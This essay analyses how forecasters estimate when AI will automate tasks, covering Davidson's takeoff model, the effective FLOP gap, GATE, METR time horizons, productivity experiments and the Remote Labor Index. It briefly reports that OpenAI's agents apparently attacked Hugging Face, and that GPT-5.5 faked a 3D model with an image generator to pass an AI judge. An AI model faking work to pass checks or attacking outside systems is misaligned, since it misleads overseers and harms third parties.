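In 2026, safety concerns also held back training. OpenAI found in July that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause further training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks that summer.

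Short pauses have little effect on a forecast. If the largest run grows 5x a year, a one-month delay leaves it 13% smaller than it would have been, and a six-month delay leaves it 55% smaller (0.35 OOMs). The loss may be temporary, because companies can keep buying chips during a pause and use them for a larger run afterwards.

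## Setting the effective compute at which tasks become automatable

Forecasting automation from effective compute requires deciding how much effective compute AI needs to automate each share of tasks. Davidson first estimates the requirement for full automation, then works back from it to the requirement for 20% of cognitive tasks, and interpolates for the shares in between.

He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles, while AI that could perform 50% might already have transformed the economy.

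### The full-automation requirement

The median estimate in Bio Anchors for training transformative AI is 10³⁵ 2020-FLOP. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds one OOM for AGI, giving a median requirement of 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP, because AGI is probably harder to build. Transformative AI only has to make the economy grow about ten times faster, and it might do that while people still perform some tasks. The extra OOM is a judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

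At the 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of an H100 that works for two years, 10³⁶ FLOP would cost 5 × 10¹⁷ dollars, or 5,000 years of world output. A developer can meet this requirement only if better algorithms and cheaper chips supply most of the increase in effective compute. Algorithms may have plenty of room to improve. *GATE* cites Cotra's estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years, 12 OOMs less than Davidson's median. That estimate somewhat understates the computation behind human abilities, since evolution did part of the work before the person was born.

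The effective compute required is very uncertain. *GATE* uses a default of about 3 × 10³⁶ and lets users choose anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. If effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, the two ends of that range would be reached eight years apart. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* lowers the requirement to about 10³², based on what AI can already do in AI research.

### From the gap to a share of tasks

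The effective FLOP gap sets the lower threshold. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, so AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks needs 10³⁶ ÷ 10⁴ = 10³² 2020-FLOP. He considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, which puts the lower threshold between 10²⁸ and 10³⁵.

For shares between 20% and 100%, he interpolates between the two requirements, as he explains in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. The simplest way to do this is with a straight line in the logarithm of effective compute, E:

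share = 20% + 80% × (log₁₀ E − 32) ÷ 4

Each OOM then adds 20 percentage points, so 10³³ gives 40%, 10³⁴ gives 60%, 10³⁵ gives 80% and 10³⁶ gives 100%. This line is an illustration. The intermediate thresholds needed to reproduce the Full Takeoff Model's results are in its code.

Davidson explains the gap using Hans Moravec's picture of AI as a rising flood. Human tasks form the landscape, with easy ones such as arithmetic in the valleys and hard ones such as science on the peaks. If each task's area matches its economic value, the gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering 20% of the land to covering all of it. A straight line between those endpoints assumes an even slope. If much of the land were a plateau, the water would cover very little for several OOMs and then a great deal at once, even with the same endpoints.

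In Davidson's model, a larger gap makes full automation arrive earlier, because the requirement for full automation stays fixed while the 20% threshold falls. With a requirement of 10³⁶, a gap of 2 OOMs puts the 20% threshold at 10³⁴, and a gap of 6 puts it at 10³⁰. In the second case, AI that can do a fifth of the work arrives much sooner and has longer to speed up the research that leads to full automation. Takeoff therefore starts and ends earlier, though it takes longer.

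### GATE's formula

*GATE* also uses a straight line in the logarithm, but it starts from the share of tasks that are already automated. Let s be that starting share, T the full-automation requirement and G the gap in OOMs. Between T ÷ 10^G and T,

share = s + (1 − s) × (log₁₀ E − log₁₀ T + G) ÷ G

Below this range the share stays at s, and above it the share is 100%.

Take a starting share of 5%, a requirement of 10³⁶, a gap of 4 OOMs and a training run of 10³⁴. The run is 2 OOMs into the gap, or halfway, so AI can do half of the remaining 95%:

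0.05 + 0.95 × (34 − 36 + 4) ÷ 4 = 0.525, or 52.5%

The straight line between Davidson's two thresholds gives 60% for the same run.

| Effective compute | Davidson's thresholds, straight line | GATE's formula, 5% starting share |
|---|---|---|
| 10³² | 20% | 5% |
| 10³³ | 40% | 28.75% |
| 10³⁴ | 60% | 52.5% |
| 10³⁵ | 80% | 76.25% |
| 10³⁶ | 100% | 100% |

Both columns have a "gap of 4 OOMs", but Davidson measures it from 20% and *GATE* from the starting share. GATE's line has to cover 95 percentage points in 4 OOMs instead of 80, so it rises by 23.75 points per OOM instead of 20. To convert between them:

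Davidson's gap = GATE's gap × 0.8 ÷ (1 − s)

With a 5% starting share, GATE's 4 OOMs correspond to 3.4 of Davidson's, and a user who wants to match Davidson's 4 OOMs would enter 4.75 in GATE.

*GATE* sets its default gap at 55% of the distance in OOMs between the largest training run at the start of 2025, which it puts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the full-automation requirement. That distance is 10.8 OOMs, so the gap is 5.9. With the default starting share of 10%, this is 5.3 OOMs by Davidson's definition. But the paper is inconsistent about where the gap begins. The formula above starts from the current share, while the appendix that derives the 55% starts from 20%. If the gap starts from 20%, the default would be 5.9 OOMs by Davidson's definition too.

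The units are a bigger problem. *GATE* uses 2025 as the base year for effective FLOP, but takes its requirement from Bio Anchors, which used 2020 algorithms, without converting it. If software efficiency tripled each year between 2020 and 2025, one 2025-FLOP is worth 243 2020-FLOP, and 3 × 10³⁶ should become about 10³⁴. Without the conversion, full automation looks 2.4 OOMs further away. The gap itself is a ratio, so changing the base year doesn't affect it as long as software gains are the same at every scale.

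E in GATE's formula also includes the benefit of extra runtime compute. With the default settings, that can raise E to about 300 times the size of the largest training run.

### What existing systems imply about the gap

The gap cannot be larger than the distance between the full-automation requirement and the largest run too small to automate 20% of tasks. When Davidson wrote, the largest known run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 11.5 OOMs below the requirement of 10³⁶. (His summary gives this limit as 7.5 OOMs, apparently a slip.) He also judged that a run 300 times larger, about 10²⁷ FLOP, would still not be enough for 20% of tasks, which reduces the limit to 9 OOMs.

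Newer runs lower the upper limit on the gap further. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP in 2025, which equals 10²⁹ to 4 × 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP if software efficiency has grown 3x to 6x a year since 2020. If Grok 4 could not readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and the requirement is 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP, the gap is at most about 7 OOMs with 3x growth, or 5.4 with 6x growth. Davidson's upper figure of 8 OOMs is possible only if the requirement is higher.

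This kind of limit depends entirely on how much compute AGI requires. If AGI needed only 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP, the *Takeoff speeds report* would put the gap at 2 to 3 OOMs. For a requirement of 10³⁸ or more, it suggests 5 to 6 OOMs. Conversely, someone with strong independent evidence for a wide gap should conclude that full automation needs more compute than they had thought. Davidson includes this among the best arguments for a slow takeoff.

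The *Takeoff speeds report* also estimates the 20% threshold from AI's economic value. Market estimates suggested that this value doubled about every two years, while training runs grew by about 1 OOM over the same period. Suppose AI in 2022 could have added $500 billion a year, about 1% of the value of cognitive work. Reaching 20% would take 4.3 more doublings, and so 4.3 OOMs, which puts the threshold at about 6 × 10²⁸.

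The result depends heavily on the starting value for the AI market, which Davidson's summary puts at $10 billion to $100 billion. Starting from $50 billion, the same method needs 7.6 doublings and gives a threshold of 10³². That happens to match his best guess, but changing the starting value tenfold moves the threshold by more than 3 OOMs, so the method can't support any particular answer. He also says he doesn't know how reliable the market estimates are.

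### The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2's, or 2.5 OOMs more. This combines a factor of 100 from physical compute with an assumed factor of 3 from better algorithms. People who have used both models have a feel for the difference this made. Davidson guesses that two more steps of the same size would take AI from 20% to 100% of language tasks, which implies a gap of 5 OOMs.

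*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, applies the same reasoning to a later pair of models. GPT-4 was about 2 OOMs beyond GPT-3, and the improvement seemed smaller than the difference between an AI that could do 20% of human jobs and one that could do all of them. The gap between those two AIs should therefore be more than 2 OOMs.

This is weak evidence because nobody has used an AI that can do 100% of jobs, so one side of the comparison has to be imagined. Davidson adds that people may be bad at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves. But the argument is at least about the kind of system the forecast concerns, and it makes a gap of 1 OOM hard to believe.

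The *Takeoff speeds report* lowers its estimate of the gap from 5 OOMs to 4 because the Chinchilla findings let developers get more out of each increase in compute. Strictly, those findings shouldn't affect the gap, since it is defined using 2020 algorithms and Chinchilla came later. But the Full Takeoff Model uses a single software multiplier for runs of every size, so it can't otherwise represent a gain that grows with scale. Shrinking the gap is a reasonable workaround, as long as the forecaster doesn't also count the gain in software efficiency. Davidson then raises the estimate back to about 5 because cognitive work is broader than language.

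Davidson gives more weight to differences between kinds of task. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of benchmarks and found that they would pass 90% on the easiest about 4 to 5 OOMs before the hardest. Davidson lowers this gap to 3 OOMs, partly because the easiest benchmark closely resembled the models' training and partly because of Chinchilla. He then adds 2 OOMs because real work is more varied than a set of tests that researchers chose to be about equally challenging. The size of this increase is a guess, but some increase is surely right.

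Training methods can widen the gap too. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, had about as many parameters as OpenAI's first GPT model but took roughly 20,000 times as much compute to train, because it used reinforcement learning. If some jobs need AI trained this way and others don't, that alone could separate their thresholds by 4 OOMs.

The game of Go suggests a smaller gap. An intermediate amateur and the best player in the world are about 2,800 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Each doubling of training compute gave DeepMind's Go program 300 to 700 points, so it could cross this range in 4 to 9 doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. Starting just below professional level reduces this to between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs. Unlike the GPT comparison, this comparison uses a real measure of human ability. But Go is one game, and most of the gap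 probably comes from differences between tasks.

### Brain size and ability

Brain size provides another way to estimate how ability grows with computation. The *Takeoff speeds report* concludes from a few studies that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson treats this as roughly the difference between being able to do less than 20% of tasks and being able to do all of them.

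To convert brain size into training compute, he assumes that an AI model ten times as large also needs ten times as much data, and therefore 100 times as much training compute. That makes the gap 2 OOMs. But people with larger brains don't have longer childhoods to learn in. If larger AI models didn't need more data either, the gap would be 1 OOM, and using a narrower IQ range of 70 to 125 would reduce it further to 0.5 OOMs.

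Comparisons with animals give less consistent results. Human brains have about three times the processing power of chimpanzee brains, and perhaps use it three times as well. If that difference is enough to cross the gap, the gap is 1 to 2 OOMs. Rat brains are about a hundredth the size of ours. If generations of selective breeding could produce rats able to do 20% of cognitive work, which Davidson thinks is "not crazy", the gap is 4 to 6 OOMs.

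The human calculation extrapolates from differences of around 10% to a factor of ten, which Davidson himself calls heroic. A more basic objection is that people's abilities tend to rise and fall together, while AI's abilities are very uneven. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head, but it can do almost nothing else. AI can therefore take over some work long before it resembles a person of low general ability, which makes the gap wider than the comparison with human brains suggests.

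### Task length

Bio Anchors defines horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before the developer can tell whether a change to the model has helped. This takes moments when the model is predicting the next word, but may take months when it is running a company, because the results of a decision are slow to appear. All else being equal, training compute rises in proportion to the horizon length, because the model must process more data for each useful lesson.

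A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds. If AI can learn 20% of tasks with a ten-second horizon but needs a one-month horizon for the rest, the gap in effective compute between the two groups is at least 5.4 OOMs. With horizons of one second and one year, the gap would be at least 7.5 OOMs.

This is the best argument for a very wide gap, but it assumes that AI can only learn long tasks by practising them from start to finish. If a model can learn the separate skills from short exercises and combine them, most of those OOMs aren't needed. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the argument little weight for similar reasons, but more if the full-automation requirement is very high, since long horizons are one of the few things that could make the requirement that high.

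### Automating part of a job

An AI that can write a good presentation from a detailed plan doesn't save much work if someone has to spend all morning putting the plan into the right format. AI may not count as able to readily perform a task like this until it can also do nearly all the work around it.

The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates the effect with 100 basic tasks. Each job uses 90 of them, and a firm can't use AI for any part of a job until AI can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the basic tasks in random order, a typical job reaches this point when AI has learned about 89 of the 100. If the tasks were spread evenly over 10 OOMs of effective compute, partial automation of a typical job would begin only after the first 8.9 OOMs.

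How well this describes the economy depends on how similar jobs are. In the example, any two jobs share at least 80 basic tasks, so AI becomes useful in nearly all jobs at about the same time. Translation and plumbing have much less in common. A 2018 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, which Davidson cites, found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but all of the tasks in few, and that firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. The need for redesign makes the gap smaller, but the spread of automatable tasks across most occupations suggests that it won't shrink to almost nothing.

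### Combining the arguments

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each argument a weight from 1 to 5.

| Argument | Suggested gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the full-automation requirement | Upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of existing systems | Tighter upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task (GPT, Go) | 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Animal brains | 3 OOMs | 2 |
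| Human brains | 2–3 OOMs | 3 |
| Task length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller | 4 |

If task length counts as 5 OOMs and human brains as 2.5, the weighted average of the five numerical estimates is 4.2 OOMs. The difficulty of partial automation lowers this a little, so Davidson's best guess of 4 is a fair summary of his evidence. But the three estimates from AI systems and training average 5 OOMs, while the two from brains average 2.7. A forecaster who finds the brain comparisons unconvincing has good reason to start from 5 and subtract something for partial automation.

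I also would not treat the arguments as independent, because several rely on the same few language models and most include an adjustment of 1 or 2 OOMs that Davidson made by judgement. A forecast should at least show results for gaps of 2, 4 and 6 OOMs.

### Lower thresholds for research

The share of AI research that AI can do matters more for the pace of progress than the share of the whole economy it can do. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research, each with its own level of automation. Research tasks become automatable at slightly lower levels of effective compute. Davidson suggests that by the time AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in the general economy, it might have automated 40% of research tasks.

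On the straight line with a 4-OOM gap, AI can perform 40% of tasks in the general economy at an effective compute of 10³³. If it can perform 40% of research tasks at 10³², and the research line has the same slope, every research threshold is 1 OOM lower than the general one. At 10³⁴, AI could then perform 80% of research tasks and 60% of tasks in general. At 10³⁵, it could perform all research tasks. The research percentages weight each task by its share of research, so they are not comparable with percentages of the whole economy.

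Thresholds are probably lower in software research because much of the work is programming, where AI has plenty of examples to learn from and tests quickly show whether the code works. Davidson also expects AI developers and chip makers to adopt AI quickly, because their internal work faces fewer regulations and less resistance from customers. But feedback on the choice of which experiments to run is slow and noisy, so the threshold for that task could be among the highest.

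Anyone who reuses the model should check this setting, which Davidson ranks fifth among the inputs that affect takeoff speed. He lists easier automation of research as one reason takeoff is faster in his simulations with varied inputs than in his single best-guess run. This suggests that the best-guess run doesn't include the full effect of easier automation.

### Starting from a distribution of tasks

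Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), whose approach *GATE* describes as similar to its own, divide work into very small tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do the share of tasks below a complexity limit, which rises as technology advances. Their model therefore requires a distribution of tasks by complexity rather than two thresholds.

The straight line assumes that tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of the compute they need, and that no task needs more than the full-automation requirement. Other distributions have no upper limit. For example, if AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP, and each further order of magnitude lets it do half of those that remain, some tasks will be left at any level of compute.

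| Effective compute | Even spread | Half of the remainder per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 10³² | 20% | 20% |
| 10³³ | 40% | 60% |
| 10³⁴ | 60% | 80% |
| 10³⁵ | 80% | 90% |
| 10³⁶ | 100% | 95% |

Under the second distribution, more tasks are automated than under the first until effective compute reaches 10³⁵ FLOP, but automation is never complete. Korinek and Suh show that this matters for wages, which can keep rising indefinitely if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but collapse if complexity has a maximum and machines reach it.

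This approach makes the assumption about the hardest tasks explicit, which is an advantage over choosing a gap and drawing a line. The assumption is no easier to check, though, because early automation reveals the easy end of the distribution and the two columns above differ most at the hard end.

### Starting from the length of tasks that AI completes

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, starts from the measured length of coding tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The group models how this length relates to effective compute, then estimates how long the tasks must become before AI could replace a company's programmers. The horizon length in Bio Anchors is a different quantity, which measures how much data an AI model needs to learn from.

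Suppose the best system completes two-hour tasks, and a forecaster thinks AI must complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. Task length must then grow 1,000-fold, or about ten doublings. If each OOM of effective compute has recently brought three doublings, the threshold is about 3.3 OOMs above the current system. These numbers are only illustrative, but the method doesn't require an estimate of the human brain's computing power or of what 2020 algorithms could have done.

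The threshold depends on a judgement about the required task length. Requiring a working month instead of a year would put it 2.1 OOMs away, and requiring ten working years would put it 4.4 OOMs away. The number of doublings in task length per OOM might also change. If a system that can plan for a month already has most of the skills needed to plan for a year, later doublings will take less compute than earlier ones.

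Coding tasks that can be tested automatically are also easier to specify than much of a programmer's job, so a system might complete tasks of the required length and still be unable to replace the programmer. And the method gives a threshold for only one occupation, so to estimate the share of all cognitive tasks that AI can automate, a forecaster still has to decide how much harder the rest of the economy is to automate than programming.

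## Testing whether more effective compute automates more tasks

Davidson's thresholds rest largely on analogies and judgement, so a forecaster needs separate evidence that larger training runs let AI take over more work. Effective compute and performance are partly linked by definition, because researchers infer software efficiency from performance and so credit a model that does surprisingly well for its FLOP with more effective compute. A real test has to use physical compute, or estimate software efficiency from one set of results and check it against another.

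### Giving professionals models of different sizes

An experimenter can assign models to people at random and measure how much the larger ones help. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professional translators who work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. To measure skill, each first translated one text without help. They then translated five more, either alone or with one of 13 language models, with each text taking about ten minutes. Three experienced translators graded the work out of seven, and a grade of six or more earned a $2 bonus, which gave participants a reason to be careful as well as quick.

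Access to any model cut translators' average time from 601 seconds to 414. Among translators who had a model, each tenfold increase in its training compute cut the time by 12.3%, raised the grade by 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations) and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. The time fell by 21.1% per tenfold increase for translators who had been slow on the first text, but by only 4.9% for those who had been fast.

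The 12.3% appears to be the average saving of 51 seconds divided by the average time. Merali's regression on the logarithm of time, in which very slow translations count for less, gives about 9%. The models also covered just over two orders of magnitude of compute, a narrow base for a forecast that spans four or more.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a similar experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models and a control group. The tasks averaged 26 minutes and included revising a financial report, evaluating contracts and making presentation slides. Participants earned $15 for adequate work and $30 for good work.

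| | Translators, 2024 | Consultants, analysts and managers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time saved per tenfold compute | 12.3% (9% in logarithms) | 6% (in logarithms) |
| Chance of a result this large if compute had no effect | 0.1% | 31% |
| Effect of compute on the quality of assisted work | 0.18 standard deviations better | None found |

The 2025 result for compute could easily be due to chance, since its implied 95% range runs from 16% less time to 6% more. The evidence for a trend over time is stronger. Participants with a model released a year later took about 8% less time, and a result that large would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

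Merali uses the two effects to divide progress between compute and algorithms. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year, or 0.79 OOMs, and each OOM cut log time by 0.061, so compute contributed 0.048 a year. The total was 0.083. Compute therefore supplied 58% of the gain, and the remaining 42% goes to algorithms. (The abstract gives 56% and 44%, but the arithmetic supports the other pair, which appears in the paper's discussion.)

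That split is very uncertain, because the range above allows compute's share to be anything from zero to 100%. The two effects also come from separate regressions, so if larger models tended to be newer, the estimated compute effect includes some algorithmic progress.

### Why time saved is not a task automated

In both experiments a person stayed in charge. If AI helps a translator finish in eight minutes instead of ten, it has saved two minutes, but it still can't do the task in the sense that Davidson's percentages require. At 12.3% per OOM, four more OOMs would cut the time by 41%, and no amount of compute would cut it to zero. On the straight line with a 4-OOM gap, the same increase takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them. These results are compatible, because a model could become good enough to work alone while people still spent several minutes checking its output.

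The 2025 experiment provides better evidence on this. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had experts grade the models' unaided output. The grade rose by 0.51 points out of seven for each tenfold increase in compute, a result very unlikely to be due to chance, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.52 working alone and about 4.3 with AI help, whichever model they used, so they improved weak models' output and worsened the strongest models' output.

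Experiments on assisted workers can therefore miss most of the improvement in what models do alone. They are also a poor guide to work that requires other software. On such tasks, AI raised total earnings by only $0.34 a minute, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. But participants had a plain chatbot with little access to tools, so these results don't show how much a model that could operate the software would have helped.

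### Capability scores and training compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on one scale, using a method that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. The method doesn't assume how ability grows with compute, so any relationship between the two comes from the data. If FLOP grow fivefold a year, their estimates imply that extra compute raises capability by about 0.27 a year and better software by about 0.30, so each accounts for about half of the progress. That is close to Merali's split, but both estimates are too uncertain for the agreement to mean much.

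Training compute explains performance at the frontier much better than it explains differences between individual models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* compares 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Training compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among those from major developers. It accounts for 88% of the estimated performance of GPT-4.5, the best model in the last part of the sample.

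Even models from the same developer differ widely in efficiency after adjusting for release date. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets as much from its compute as one at the 10th would get from 41 times as much. That gap is 1.6 OOMs, and anyone who estimates a single model's effective compute from its FLOP and an average software trend could be wrong by that much. If the share of tasks rises by 20 percentage points per OOM, an error of 1.6 OOMs shifts the predicted share by 32 points.

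### Task length if compute slows

Exams are very different from work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead tracks the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how much of the growth depends on compute.

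They assume that task length depends on effective training compute, and that software efficiency improves as developers spend more compute on experiments. Since compute and task length both grew at steady rates, the relationship between them has to be a power law:

task length = constant × (software efficiency × training FLOP)^γ

The growth rate of task length is then proportional to the growth rate of compute. If a developer's compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks its models can complete also grows half as fast. With human researchers added as an input, halving compute growth still cuts growth in task length by about 45%.

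The estimate of γ uses the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families because the models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. It is about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the tasks 2.8 times as long, about one and a half doublings. Going from two-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks would then take 6.6 OOMs, twice as many as in the earlier illustration, which assumed three doublings per OOM.

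OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability the delay is longer, at seven years, because more of the required progress falls after the slowdown. These delays are too long if AI researchers drive rapid software progress without more compute, which the model assumes won't happen.

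The evidence for the power law is limited. It comes from 30 data points across two model families, and the team inferred Qwen's task lengths from benchmark scores. The curves also flatten at the top. If that flattening is real, delays grow, and AI that completes one-week tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

Recent progress doesn't fit the estimate either. With γ at 0.45, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year for the length of tasks AI can complete to double every seven months. That is plausible, since fivefold growth in FLOP and three- to sixfold growth in software efficiency multiply to 15- to 30-fold. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would require growth of more than 500-fold a year. METR later lowered recent values by up to 20%, too little to close the gap. Developers have probably found training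 methods, such as reinforcement learning on programming tasks, that increase the length of tasks AI can complete much more per FLOP than the Llama and Qwen results imply. A forecaster could count that as software progress, but then software efficiency has grown much faster for programming than for most other work, so no single multiplier describes both.

### Thousands of workplace tasks

METR's tasks are mostly about software. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 models on 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They kept the 63% of the catalogue's tasks on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save workers at least 10% of their time, and had GPT-5 write realistic examples. People with experience in the occupation then rated the models' answers from 1 to 9 without being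 told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers reached that standard, 50% matched an average worker and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, the success rate would reach 88% to 97% on most of the tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this projection as an upper bound because compute may not keep growing as fast.

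Longer tasks were only slightly harder, with each tenfold increase in length lowering the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. The slope in METR's data is four times as steep. When the slope is steep, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. A shallow slope means that AI improves at tasks of every length together, like a rising tide.

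The shallow slope also makes doubling times misleading. Raising a model's success rate from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Making tasks ten times as long subtracts 0.27, so the improved model could handle tasks 43 times as long at its old success rate. On METR's slope, the same improvement would lengthen tasks by a factor of only 2.6. Forecasters shouldn't compare doubling times from data with such different slopes, even though both numbers are correct.

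These results allow a rough check on the effective FLOP gap. In the spring of 2024, leading models succeeded at about 67% of six-minute tasks and 44% of five-day tasks. At the measured rate of improvement, success on the long tasks lagged success on the short ones by a little under three years. If effective compute grew 15- to 30-fold a year, that lag equals 3 to 4 OOMs, close to Davidson's best guess of 4. The agreement is partly luck, because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty and the sample leaves out work that a language model can't help with.

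Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length. This pattern remained after adjusting for size and release date together. Effective compute puts FLOP and software on a single scale, where a tenfold gain from either counts the same, but here the two seem to help with different tasks. This evidence is only suggestive, because parameter count is a rough guide to training compute.

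The models would probably succeed less often in real jobs, because each prompt contained all the information needed, the answers were at most 700 words, and the models didn't have to open files or talk to anyone.

### Paid projects completed by AI alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real freelance jobs, using the harder standard of a client who pays for finished work. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good.

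At launch in October 2025, the best system managed this on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 managed it on 15.8% by July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, lists Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead on 10 November with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

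This is the best evidence that AI can increasingly do whole pieces of work without a person. It is much weaker evidence about training compute, because no developer has published the FLOP for these models. The test conditions also became more generous. The first systems had a budget of $30 per project. By July the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also allowed up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised the work until it passed review. Some of the improvement therefore came from runtime compute and better tools.

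The 41.3% score also doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work, because the benchmark excludes projects that involve dealing with clients or take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

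### Data may run short before compute does

More FLOP can't help much if a developer has nothing useful to train on. In the scaling law for loss, the term B/D^β depends only on the amount of text, D, so if the text is fixed, the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 models of every size on the same text, and Whitfill and colleagues suggest that this may be why task length flattened for the largest. When they replaced each model's FLOP with the least FLOP needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of parameters and text, the share of variation that their line explained rose from 91% to 95%.

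Reinforcement learning faces a different shortage, of tasks whose results a computer can score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a room in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model. If a developer trained an AI model on such a judge's scores, the AI might learn to produce convincing fakes as compute increased.

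Compute can partly make up for a shortage of data, because models can write training text, invent exercises and check answers. Even the lenient judge put the models in nearly the right order, so it would give some useful signal. Text, training tasks and FLOP have also tended to grow together, which makes compute a fair index of the whole effort. If data becomes moderately scarce while chips remain plentiful, a forecaster can represent this as slower growth in software efficiency, which already includes improvements in data. But if some jobs have no usable feedback at all, the thresholds for automating them could be out of reach at any level of compute that developers can afford.

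### Abilities are uneven

AI may not learn tasks in the fixed order, from easy to hard, that a single scale seems to imply. On the freelance projects, success didn't fall as the time a person needed went up. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation and repair, and task length made no detectable difference in about half of the occupational groups.

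A developer's choices affect which tasks its models can automate first. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that efficiency varies 41-fold among models from the same developer on MMLU-Pro but 186-fold on a test of difficult mathematics, possibly because some developers trained specifically for mathematics. A model's effective compute therefore depends on the test used to measure it.

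Each task needs a threshold of effective compute, but the thresholds don't have to follow how hard the tasks are for people or how long they take. The share of tasks AI can do can still rise predictably. The forecast only requires that models with similar effective compute can do a similar share of the work, even if one is better at accounts and another at animation. Ho and colleagues were able to place 179 models on one scale, which suggests that most abilities improve together.

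When models are uneven in different ways, a threshold for the best single model understates what AI as a whole can do. Suppose two models can each do 30% of all tasks, and 20% of all tasks are ones both can do. An employer with access to both models can automate 40%.

### Progress may jump

Davidson puts the chance of a large discontinuity near human level at about 6%. If one occurred, a small increase in effective compute would take AI across most of the gap, and the gradual thresholds would be useless for predicting when the last stages of automation would happen.

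The workplace study is evidence against sudden automation of text-based tasks, since leading models improved gradually on tasks of every length. But it averages over thousands of tasks. If AI mastered each one suddenly but at a different time, the average would still rise smoothly. So the study suggests that a wide range of work is less likely to become automatable all at once, but particular jobs could still change suddenly.

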